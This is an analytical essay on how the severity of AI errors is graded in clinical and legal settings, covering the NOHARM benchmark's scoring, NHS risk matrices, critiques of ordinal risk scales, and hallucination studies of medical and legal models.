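Suppose a minor error carries a penalty of 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 10. A 500-word visit summary with the ibuprofen error, which is critical, and two clumsy phrases, which are minor, has a penalty of 12 and scores 97.6. Another 500-word summary whose only faults are twelve clumsy phrases gets the same score. If the first summary ran to 1,000 words with no further errors, its score would rise to 98.8, although the harm to the patient would be the same.

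*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) presents a calibrated version in which users set a passing range to suit the kind of text. This makes scores easier to read, but a long text could still pass with one critical error. Adding a rule that any critical error fails the text would be safer for medical use.

Lommel and colleagues also warn against scoring small samples. They estimate that a stable score requires more than 200 sentences, and the notes in the CREOLA study averaged 29. A reviewer who reads a whole note can score that note, but the score is a poor predictor of how the scribe will do on the next one.

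In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, the translation researchers Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) dropped the critical level and kept only major, minor and neutral, because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. This seems sensible for general-purpose translation, but in medicine it would put an error that leads to a needless blood test in the same class as one that doubles a dose.

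### NOHARM: grading actions instead of text

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, combines a harm scale from patient safety with a weighted score like MQM's. It is the most developed severity scheme for language models so far, and its details show how much a reported harm rate depends on choices that few readers will look up.

Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford and narrowed them to 149 candidate cases. Specialists reviewed the candidates, and a single objection was enough to reject a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and 1,000 variants with small changes that physicians selected. Models did worse on the variants, and the weaker models lost proportionally more.

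To list everything a doctor might do in each case, the team then had eight language models propose actions, both good and bad. The models produced 17,278, and a physician merged the duplicates with some help from two models, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. A typical action is to start a named antibiotic at a given dose for five days. Since models wrote the list, it may lack sensible actions that none of the eight proposed, and a model tested later would get no credit for recommending them.

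Three physicians independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The three were either all specialists or two specialists and a general internist. The full panel had 29 members, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists. When a new model is tested, an automated grader identifies which of the listed actions the model recommended.

### The nine-point scale

The ratings follow the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which experts rate a medical action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. They ignore cost. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the action is inappropriate, 4 to 6 that its value is uncertain, and 7 to 9 that it is appropriate. Wu and colleagues attached the WHO's harm classes to the two ends:

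| Rating | The action is | Harm from getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe if the doctor omits it |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate if omitted |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild if omitted |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild if the doctor does it |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate if done |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe if done |

Severity is the rating's distance from 5. A rating above 5 means the danger is in failing to act, and a rating below 5 means it is in acting. For the patient on a blood thinner, "warn against ibuprofen" might get a 9 and "recommend ibuprofen" a 1, so omitting the warning and recommending the drug would both be severe errors.

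This puts omissions and false advice on a single scale, which most of the note-checking studies don't do. The scale has no separate level for death, so an action that might kill the patient and one that might cause a major disability both count as severe. The raters ignored financial cost, so many wasteful actions are rated uncertain.

### What 95.5% concordance means

The three physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, meaning that all three fell within a 3-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9.

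That example shows how lenient the standard is. A physician who gives a 7 thinks omitting the action would do mild harm, and one who gives a 9 thinks it would do severe harm, but any three ratings between 7 and 9 are concordant by definition, as are any three between 1 and 3. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence that the experts agreed on whether a doctor should do something, but weak evidence that they agreed on how much harm a mistake would do.

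Wu and colleagues also report 84% near-perfect concordance, meaning that the ratings differ by at most one point. This measure is more informative, but one point is still the difference between moderate and severe.

### The unanimity rule

An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, so omitting an action rated 9, 9 and 9 is a severe error. Omitting one rated 9, 9 and 8 is a moderate error, even though two physicians thought the patient could come to severe harm. The same rule presumably applies at the next tier down, so omitting an action rated 9, 9 and 7 would be a mild error.

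The unanimity rule lowers the reported rates of severe harm, possibly by a lot. Suppose each of the three physicians independently has an 80% chance of recognising a truly severe action as severe. All three will agree on only 51% of such actions (0.8³), and the rest will count as moderate or mild. A majority vote would classify about 90% as severe. The 80% is invented, and real experts' judgements are not independent, but the direction of the effect is certain.

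The rule makes it hard for a critic to dismiss a severe rating in NOHARM as one nervous specialist's opinion. However, a danger that only one or two of the raters know about never reaches the top tier. For example, a haematologist might recognise a rare drug interaction that an internist would miss.

### The harm rates

NOHARM's severe-harm rate is the share of cases with at least one severe error. It ranges from 2.9% to 24.6% across models, though the abstract of the 2026 revision gives a maximum of 22.6% for its 28 main models. The unanimity rule makes these rates conservative.

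The lowest severe-error rates also depend on very few cases. Three severe errors in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%. The 1,000 variants add less information than their number suggests because they are versions of the same 100 cases. Wu and colleagues sensibly account for this when they calculate uncertainty, and they couldn't statistically distinguish the leading models.

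A doctor who only reassures the patient omits every necessary action, and this was rated severely harmful in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, there was apparently no action that all three experts thought would be severely harmful to omit. A model could cause severe harm in those cases only by recommending something dangerous, which models seldom did. The worst model's 24.6% rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it is two thirds of the rate for doing nothing.

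The cases were outpatient questions of fairly low urgency. In an emergency department, doing nothing would presumably be far more dangerous, and a model's omissions might be too.

### The weights

The severe-error rate excludes moderate and mild errors, so Wu and colleagues also calculate a weighted score. In the revised version, a mild error counts as 1 point, a moderate error as 8 and a severe error as 24.

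A case might have four necessary actions. Omitting one would do severe harm (weight 24), omitting either of two others would do moderate harm (weight 8 each), and omitting the last would do mild harm (weight 1), so the weights total 41. A response that misses one of the moderate actions scores 33/41 = 0.80, and one that misses the severe action scores 17/41 = 0.41. Both responses cover three of the four actions, so an unweighted score would be 0.75 for each.

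This number is the weighted *recall*, the share of the right actions that the model recommended. *Precision* falls when the model recommends actions it shouldn't. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that sits closer to the lower number. With a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.60, F1 is 0.69. Longer answers had better recall because a model that lists everything will include most of the right actions, so Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty for length.

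The weights are not based on any measurement of harm. They treat a severe harm as 24 times as bad as a mild one. Under the WHO's definitions, this implies that 25 patients having a brief upset stomach is worse than one patient needing emergency surgery to survive. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher.

Wu and colleagues instead chose weights that kept the rankings stable. They tried many combinations and checked how much the model ranking changed when a weight moved up or down by one. They then took the lowest weights for which the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) reached 0.95. At that level, about 2.5% of model pairs swap places, or around 9 of the 378 pairs among 28 models.

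This is a reasonable way to keep a ranking from depending on an arbitrary decimal. But high weights pass the test more easily than low ones, because a step from 2 to 3 is a 50% increase and a step from 24 to 25 is a 4% increase. Taking the lowest weights that pass limits this effect but doesn't remove it. The test also doesn't compare 1:8:24 with very different weights, such as 1:10:200, which a patient might prefer.

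Freitag and colleagues had chosen their weights in a similar way. They fixed minor errors at 1, tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors, and settled on 5 as the best balance between stable rankings and telling systems apart. They tested stability by resampling the data, which shows whether the ranking would hold for a different set of texts. Even the most stable weights can still produce unstable rankings. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights on resampled data, and the most stable set, 1:5:10, had a rank correlation of only 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The other three were all around 0.05.

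The table below scores the four-action case under several sets of weights:

| Weights (mild:moderate:severe) | Misses one moderate action | Misses both moderate actions | Misses the severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1:5:10 (as in MQM) | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1:5:25 (earlier NOHARM) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 1:8:24 (revised NOHARM) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

With equal weights, missing both moderate actions scores worse than missing the severe one. The two score the same with MQM's weights, and missing the severe action scores clearly worse with either set of NOHARM weights.

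As the last two rows show, Wu and colleagues changed their weights between versions. A severe error used to count as much as five moderate ones and now counts as much as three. Under the earlier weights, a model that misses one severe action loses 25 points and does worse than a model that misses four moderate ones, which loses 20. Under the revised weights, they lose 24 and 32 points, so the ranking reverses, although both sets of weights passed a stability test.

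### People and models on the same scale

Because the experts graded actions, Wu and colleagues could score physicians the same way as models. In a randomised trial, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with conventional resources only and some with access to GPT-5.4. Access to the model improved their weighted scores, but they still scored much lower than the leading models alone. The chat records show that physicians often left out good advice the model had just given them.

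Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Counselling, such as telling a patient when to come back, accounted for a larger share of the physicians' errors than of the models'. A physician might do this at every visit without thinking to write it in a plan, and the grader would count it as an omission. This would add errors only to the physicians' count, because the models have no such habits.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether NOHARM measures anything that ordinary benchmarks miss. Other benchmarks typically explained 53% of the variation in severe-error rates across all the models, but only 9% among the better half. Wu and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks are weak predictors of safety among frontier models. That may be right, but correlations nearly always shrink when the models being compared are similar, and they shrink further when one or two cases can noticeably change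 a model's severe-error rate.

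## From a severity grade to the consequence for the work

An error's effect in a particular clinic depends on its severity, but also on how often the model makes it, whether anyone catches it, how many people it reaches and whether they can undo the result.

The reversed ibuprofen instruction shows how much these things matter. Suppose an AI scribe writes 1,000 visit summaries for patients on blood thinners, and the doctor has warned every one of them off ibuprofen (the numbers are invented):

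1. The scribe turns "do not take" into "take" in 40 summaries.
2. Doctors correct 30 of the 40 before signing, so 10 patients go home with a wrong instruction.
3. Eight of the 10 remember what the doctor said or ask a pharmacist. The other two take the tablets.
4. One in 50 patients who take the tablets has a bleed that needs hospital treatment.

This is 0.04 bleeds per 1,000 summaries, or one per 25,000. A clinic with 100 such visits a year would expect one bleed every 250 years. A vendor whose scribe handles a million such visits a year would expect 40 a year, from the same sentence with the same severity grade.

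Most of the consequences in this example are lost staff time, not injuries. The doctors spent some time correcting 30 drafts, and the pharmacist spent some dealing with worried patients. Errors also become harder to correct the later they are found. A doctor can fix a draft in seconds, but once the patient has taken the summary home, someone has to notice the mistake and phone them. If the mistake leads to a bleed in the brain, the damage may be permanent.

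### The risk matrix

Asgari's team reduced this chain to two judgements. They gave errors one of five consequence classes and one of five likelihood bands, and a table called a risk matrix turned each pair into a score. The consequence classes depend on the injury and on whether it affects one patient or several:

| Class | If one patient is affected | If several are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or inconvenience | |
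| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, or inconvenience |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
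| Catastrophic | | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery |

Any injury moves up exactly one class when it affects more than one patient, whether two or two thousand. Unlike the WHO harm classes, these classes cover psychological harm, so three weeks of dread after a false cancer diagnosis would probably be "significant".

Asgari and colleagues define the likelihood bands in percentages, based on how many notes out of 25 contain the error. The scores below are from the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which uses the same classes and bands but defines the bands only in words (medium is "possible", for instance).

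| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each score determines the action required. A 4 or 5 is unacceptable and requires eliminating or controlling the risk. A 3 is undesirable and acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action. An error that could kill several patients scores at least 3, however rare it is.

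### Where the matrix comes from

The medical-device standards that Asgari and colleagues cite include ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. An early version, ISO (1998), already defined risk by how often a hazard is likely to cause harm and how severe that harm is. The current edition, ISO (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it doesn't specify the acceptable levels.

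The NHS documents do specify them. Their definitions of the classes and bands match Asgari's almost word for word, so the tables very probably came from NHS practice rather than directly from ISO. England has two safety standards for health software, both introduced in 2009. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), known as DCB0129, applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use the software, so a buyer may score the same hazards that the vendor has already scored. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from an NHS trust in the north of England, contains the same matrix.

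Neither standard was written with language models in mind. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current versions don't adequately address artificial intelligence or ambient voice technology, which includes AI scribes. The consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

### One reversed instruction, three scores

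Suppose a developer tests a scribe on 25 consultations and finds the reversed ibuprofen instruction in one note. Scoring it takes four steps:

1. *Choose an outcome.* The patient has a stomach bleed and recovers within weeks, which is a severe injury with quick recovery.
2. *Count the patients.* There is one, so the class is considerable.
3. *Find the band.* One note in 25 is 4%, which is low.
4. *Look up the score.* Low and considerable give 2, so the developer may leave the error alone if fixing it would cost more than it is worth.

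Another assessor could reasonably have chosen a different outcome, or used the frequency of the bleed instead of the frequency of the error. The last column below uses the invented rate of one bleed in 25,000 summaries, or 0.004%. (Deaths would be rarer still, but there is no lower band.)

| Outcome | Class | Score from the error rate | Score from the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient bleeds and recovers | Considerable | 2 | 2 |
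| One patient dies | Major | 3 | 2 |
| Several patients die | Catastrophic | 4 | 3 |

The same sentence can be tolerable, undesirable or unacceptable. The last row is plausible, because a widely used scribe can make the same mistake in thousands of clinics. It is unclear from the tables whether to count the patients in one incident or all the patients the fault reaches. For a product with a million users, counting all of them moves almost every hazard up a class, so a safety report should state which count was used.

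### Bands that are too wide for the data

The medium band runs from 10% to 60%, so a developer who cuts an error from 14 in 25 notes to 3 in 25 gets the same score, even though the error has become nearly four fifths less frequent. Asgari and colleagues made the band wide on purpose, because outputs vary and some errors depend on context. That is a fair reason to distrust small differences, but not to ignore large ones. Printing the count next to the score would solve most of the problem.

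At the other end of the scale, 25 notes are too few to show that an error is rare. One occurrence in 25 notes is already a rate of 4%, so an error can count as "very low" only if it never appears. But a scribe that makes a particular error in 11% of its notes, which is in the medium band, still has about a 5% chance of producing 25 notes without it. To be reasonably confident that a rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 notes with no such error.

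### The frequency of errors and the frequency of harm

ISO's definition of risk concerns how often harm occurs, whereas the CREOLA bands record how often an error occurs in a note. In the ibuprofen example, the two frequencies differ by a factor of a thousand.

In defence of Asgari and colleagues, using the error rate errs on the side of caution, because the harm rate can't exceed it as long as each note can harm only one patient. They also worked mainly with mock consultations, where no pharmacist or patient could catch an error.

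But the caution exaggerates the danger of some errors more than others. A doctor will usually notice an invented spinal examination because they know they didn't do one. A missing allergy is much easier to overlook. If both occur in 4% of notes and could do equal harm, the matrix gives them equal scores, even though the missing allergy is more dangerous.

Device engineers can separate the two frequencies using an annex to ISO 14971, which splits the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that the situation then leads to harm. For the scribe, P1 might be the chance that a patient goes home with the wrong instruction, and P2 the chance that this patient then bleeds.

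Not everyone finds this split useful. In *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a discussion on a forum for regulatory professionals, Dan O'Leary called it "pedagogical and not practical" and pointed out that the annex creates no requirements. Bills, a consultant in the same discussion, said more mildly that every risk tool has limits and people should work within them.

*Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, from the British standards body BSI, puts less weight on probabilities in general. It treats the chance of a software fault as so hard to estimate that assessors should usually judge such risks on severity alone. They should focus on tracing the sequence of events that leads to harm and finding where it could be interrupted.

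That advice dates from 2009 and seems too pessimistic for language models. Reviewers can read a scribe's notes to measure how often it reverses an instruction. They can also plant reversals in drafts and count how many doctors correct. In a tiny example from the emergency department study, five of six physicians removed a splint that the model had invented. Drug safety research can supply the chance of bleeding for a patient on blood thinners who takes ibuprofen. The hardest number to get is probably how many patients would follow a written instruction that contradicts what their doctor told them.

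### When the matrix ranks risks wrongly

The scores are also only ranks, so a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this can lead to bad decisions. Typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

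The NHS matrix can also rank the less harmful of two errors higher. Suppose one error appears in 9% of notes and could cause a severe injury with quick recovery (low likelihood, considerable severity, score 2). Another appears in 61% of notes and could cause a minor injury with slow recovery (high likelihood, significant severity, score 3). The second error ranks higher, but if both are equally likely to get past the doctor and a severe injury is more than about seven times as bad as a minor one, the first does more harm.

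Cox's most serious charge is that matrices can be worse than useless when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the argument. Take a matrix with only two levels on each axis, and define risk as frequency times severity. A hazard that is low on both counts is rated low, and one that is high on just one count is rated medium. Now suppose the two quantities trade off in a straight line, for example

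$$\text{frequency} = 0.75 - \text{severity}$$

with both measured from 0 to 1 and "high" starting at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so its rating is low and its risk is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so its rating is medium, but its risk is only 0.035. Every medium hazard on this line carries less risk than every low one, and someone who chose priorities by tossing a coin would do better.

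Model errors may well follow a similar but less neat pattern. In the CREOLA notes, for instance, minor omissions were about five times as common as major ones.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the objection on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low, though the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Misrankings appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data.

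This is mildly reassuring, but it is one example with 12 data points. The researchers also assigned the severity values by judgement, as powers of ten, so the "true" risks were partly a matter of opinion. They recommend still using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

They also describe some repairs. One is to use logarithmic scales, where each band might be ten times the one below. Another, used for drinking water safety in Alberta, is to score frequency and consequence numerically and multiply the scores before placing a risk in the matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal scales with probability distributions. For a scribe, that would mean putting a range on every step of the ibuprofen chain. The result would show how uncertain the final figure is, unlike a score of 2, but some of the ranges would be guesses.

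The scores also can't be added together, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard that lists this among the technique's limitations. A note with ten separate errors that each score 2 has no overall score, even though a doctor would probably want to throw it away.

### An audit that counts errors by consequence

A reviewer can skip likelihood, sort errors by what they could change, and count each kind separately. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) did this for orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. In May and June 2026, they asked five general-purpose models 100 questions, with no search tools available. Forty-five of the questions contained a planted falsehood, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones.

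| Tier | What the error could do | Example | Answers (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Change a treatment decision | Explaining a treatment protocol that doesn't exist | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational | Waste time or money | Giving specifications for a bracket nobody makes | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic | Make the answer harder to check | Citing a paper that nobody can find | 420 (84.0%) |
| Any hallucination | | | 449 (89.8%) |

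One answer can fall into several tiers. Hallucinations of any kind were about seven times as common as clinical ones. The overall rate of 89.8% is somewhat inflated, because 78 of the 449 answers behind it were counted as hallucinated only because a database lookup had failed and nobody had checked the citation. Without counting those 78, the rate is 74.2%, a little under six times the clinical rate.

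| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

The spread between models shrank from 27 percentage points to six. Allaf and Ozcan attribute the larger spread mostly to citations. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer, and nearly half were untraceable, while Claude gave 3.0, and about one in six was untraceable. Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently.

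Allaf and Ozcan's table shows almost the same ranking on both measures, with only DeepSeek and GPT-4o changing places. The absolute spread between models is smaller for clinical hallucinations partly because these are rarer, but the relative spread is larger. Llama had 37% more answers with a hallucination than Claude, and 60% more with a clinical one. The better reason for caution is that the clinical gap between them is only six questions. No two models differed significantly once Allaf and Ozcan corrected for making ten comparisons, and they estimated that the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a gap of this size, so the models could be equally safe or Llama could be noticeably worse.

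The sevenfold gap depends on where the clinical tier begins. Allaf and Ozcan tried six definitions:

| What counts as clinical | Share of answers | Gap to 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Invented protocols only | 11.4% | 7.9-fold |
| Also outdated clinical claims | 11.6% | 7.7-fold |
| Also numbers judged wrong (the reported definition) | 13.0% | 6.9-fold |
| Also invented devices | 24.8% | 3.6-fold |
| Also any unsourced numbers | 33.0% | 2.7-fold |
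| Everything except untraceable citations | 43.6% | 2.1-fold |

Under the last three definitions, the models did differ significantly overall. The biggest jump comes from invented devices, and whether they belong in the clinical tier depends on who would catch the error. An orthodontist who tries to order a nonexistent bracket will find out from the supplier, but could follow an invented protocol without anything going visibly wrong at first, because nobody has to supply it.

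The main weakness is that no clinician judged how serious each answer was. Allaf and Ozcan assigned whole categories of error to tiers by rule, and settled the tiers only after their main analysis. Under the rule for invented protocols, an answer counted only if the question contained a planted falsehood, the answer ran to at least 500 characters, and it expressed no doubt. (Ignoring expressions of doubt would raise the clinical share slightly, to 14.4%.)

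Clinical errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a planted falsehood and in 1.8% of answers to the rest. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, which would not have counted a protocol that a model invented in reply to an ordinary question. The error rate also varied with the kind of falsehood. Among planted questions about skull measurements and biomechanics, where most of the falsehoods were protocols, concepts or equations, 28 of 40 answers contained clinical errors. None of the 40 answers did for planted questions about cases and landmark studies, where the falsehoods were papers, people or trials. A different mix of planted falsehoods would have changed the overall rate of 13.0%, so it is a poor guide to how often an orthodontist would meet a dangerous answer in practice.

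Experts did judge one part of the audit. An automated check flagged 53 answers for numerical claims without a verified source, and the two researchers, both orthodontists, rated them without knowing which model had written them. They found wrong numbers in nine answers and acceptable but unsourced numbers in 36, and they couldn't settle the other eight. A reviewer who treated "unsourced" as "wrong" would therefore have been mistaken about at least 36 of the 53. The orthodontists didn't check unflagged answers in the same way, so nobody knows how many wrong numbers the automated check missed.

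Errors in the epistemic tier can cause harm. Allaf and Ozcan point out that a fabricated citation takes away the reader's means of checking the advice it supports. In the ibuprofen chain, such an error would cause harm at the second or third step, by making people less likely to catch a dangerous mistake.

### Potential and observed harm

The label "clinically consequential", given to 65 of the 500 answers, describes *potential harm*, which is what could happen if someone relied on the error. Nobody acted on the answers, so there was no *observed harm*, which is what patients actually suffer. The CREOLA scores and the harm rates in NOHARM also measure potential harm. Bickmore and colleagues came a little closer to observed harm, since their participants said what they would do after hearing an answer, but none of them did it. None of these studies followed a graded error through to a patient's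 outcome.

At one bleed per 25,000 summaries, such a study would need about 75,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Patients on blood thinners also bleed for other reasons, so the researchers would need a comparison group and far more than one bleed. It would be much cheaper to observe the earlier steps, such as how many reversed instructions remain after the doctor signs the summary and how many patients follow them.

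A record with no observed harm can also be misleading. If one careful pharmacist catches every wrong instruction, the clinic will have no injuries to report, and the scribe will look safe even though its errors could harm patients when that pharmacist is away.

Hospitals can still use real incidents to correct their earlier guesses. At TEWV, staff report a suspected software safety problem to the clinical safety officer, who reviews it with clinical and technical experts. The trust raises it with the supplier if necessary. The officer then revisits the hazard log, which lists known risks and their scores. The incident may reveal a new hazard, change the score of an existing one, or show that a safeguard works less well than the trust had assumed.

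For the scribe, the log might list "reversed instruction" as a hazard and "the doctor checks the draft" as the safeguard. If a patient then phones to ask why the summary recommends ibuprofen, the trust learns that a doctor signed a dangerous draft, even though nobody has been hurt. The officer might then raise the likelihood by one band, which could also raise the score.

This depends on someone reporting the problem, and a patient who follows the wrong instruction and feels fine has no reason to phone. Participants in NHS England's focus groups on the safety standards thought that monitoring after a system goes live needed strengthening.

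## Severity grading in law, finance and engineering

A hospital may learn of a model's mistake from a patient, but a law firm is more likely to learn of one from opposing counsel, who has good reason to look for mistakes and report them to the judge. A false statement in a court filing can therefore do damage even if nobody believes it, because the lawyer who signed the filing is accountable for it.

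### Three errors in one brief

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord who hasn't returned a deposit after 45 days, and the tenant's lawyer has a model draft the brief. The draft cites a case that doesn't exist. It also cites a real case as holding that late landlords owe double the deposit, although that case was about eviction notices. It gives the deadline for returning a deposit as 21 days, which is California's rule, but the tenant's state allows 60.

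| Error | The filing | The client | The lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Loses a citation, and the court may strike the whole brief | Loses little if a real case supports the same point | Risks a fine or worse, because the mistake is easy to prove |
| Real case, false holding | Loses the argument for double payment | Gets less money than the lawyer had led them to expect | Risks a fine, but can sometimes defend the reading as a stretch |
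| Another state's rule | Fails, because the tenant sued too early | Has paid for a lawsuit with no basis yet | Looks careless, and the client may sue |

A false holding can also harm the opposing party. If nobody notices it, the tenant wins money the landlord doesn't owe. A legal reviewer therefore has to decide whose loss counts. Clinical scales don't need a rule for this, since a wrong dose rarely benefits anyone.

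A correct statement can be attributed to an invented source. The court order in *OShea v Novak* (2025) quotes a statement of law that ChatGPT had attributed to Justice Scalia. The judge called the statement "absolutely correct" but added that Scalia never wrote it. If severity means the chance of changing a decision, a correct rule with a false source is a minor error, but courts still punish lawyers for false sources.

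Invented cases also remain common enough to matter. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked the citations. The share that were nonexistent or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At that last rate, a brief with 60 citations would contain about four bad ones. (OpenAI has released newer models since.)

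False holdings are harder to find because the case exists, so someone has to read it to notice the error. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking commercial legal research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. A tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case that doesn't say that. A defence lawyer could then build a client's whole trial on that answer. Demir and Canbaz (2026) argue in *When Citations Mislead?* that one unsupported statement about a real authority can materially alter a legal analysis while still sounding plausible.

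Liu and colleagues also planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had models search for them. GPT-5 with search tools reliably found invented cases, but it found 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its overall recall of 84.4% and F1 of 55.0% imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

A rule from the wrong jurisdiction can pass every citation check because, like California's 21-day limit, it is a real rule in a real statute. Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, calls this error "jurisdictional slippage" in *AI and the Courts* and lists it among the signs of unverified AI use, along with ignoring decisions that bind the court. A reviewer needs to know the local law to catch it, which is a good reason to have a local lawyer do the review.

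### What "major" means in a legal study

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, tested whether chatbots are more accurate about the law in some cities than in others. They took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic, and removed any clue to each problem's location. They asked three late-2024 models about each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, name a law with its exact section, and summarise that section.

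Two of the researchers, both lawyers who had practised, looked up each law and compared it with the summary. An *accurate* summary was right in all essential respects, and one with a *minor hallucination* was right in most. Anything worse was a *major hallucination*. Both lawyers graded 201 of the answers, excluding those in which the model had said that no law applied, and their kappa was 0.66. That figure covers all the labels, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on the line between minor and major.

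| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Share of hallucinations that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 53% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 68% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 75% |

The Sydney answers had about a third more hallucinations than the Los Angeles answers, and nearly twice as many major ones. The difference between the cities is too large to be due to chance. State law seems to have been a particular weakness in the Sydney answers. All 32 answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy statute contained a hallucination, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's federal employment statute.

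"Major" here describes how far a summary is from the text of the law, not what would happen to someone who relied on it. One Los Angeles answer gave the right deadline for returning a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, and the lawyers sensibly graded that as minor. A Sydney answer said that a court can issue an arrest warrant if a defendant absconds, but cited a section about parole. This counted as major, although a defendant who read it would have had a fair idea of the danger. Conversely, a summary that got only the deadline wrong might pass as right in "most" essential respects, yet a tenant could lose a claim by relying on it.

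Curran and colleagues also didn't penalise a model for missing a law. Gemini said that no written law applied in 75 of its 300 answers, while GPT-4o did so in 10 and Claude in one. The study kept these answers in the total without counting them as errors. On its figures, the three models look about equally reliable, with hallucinations in 52% to 56% of answers. Among answers that cited a law, the rate was 71% for Gemini, 56% for Claude and 54% for GPT-4o. Gemini probably left out laws that a tenant or employee needed to know about.

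Invented laws appeared in only 0.5% of answers. Nearly all the errors involved a real law that the model had misdescribed or cited at the wrong section, so a reviewer who checked only whether each law existed would have missed them.

### Many kinds of error, few grades of harm

The most detailed legal classification comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*. They tested 18 AI agents, which are models that can search and use tools over several steps, on 3,414 questions, drawn mostly from Chinese legal benchmarks and exams. Their list of errors has 27 kinds. It separates a fabricated source from a real source that the agent misapplied, and both from a wrong deadline, a wrong court, and an invented fact about the case. (Their "jurisdiction error" means the wrong court or venue, so it wouldn't cover California's deposit rule.)

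Legal practitioners helped develop this list. Annotators with legal training checked or wrote the reference answers, and experts corrected checklists that a Claude model had drafted for each question. A model then applied the checklists to the agents' work. The experts therefore determined what counted as an error but didn't grade how bad each one was.

Zhou and colleagues report a "severity score", which is the number of kinds of error an answer contains divided by the number that could apply. If ten kinds could apply, an answer whose only fault is a wrong deadline scores 0.1. An answer that gives the right deadline but cites the wrong paragraph and confuses the rank of two statutes scores 0.2, although a client would much prefer it. The score measures how varied the errors are, so a reviewer who wanted to measure severity would have to weight the 27 kinds.

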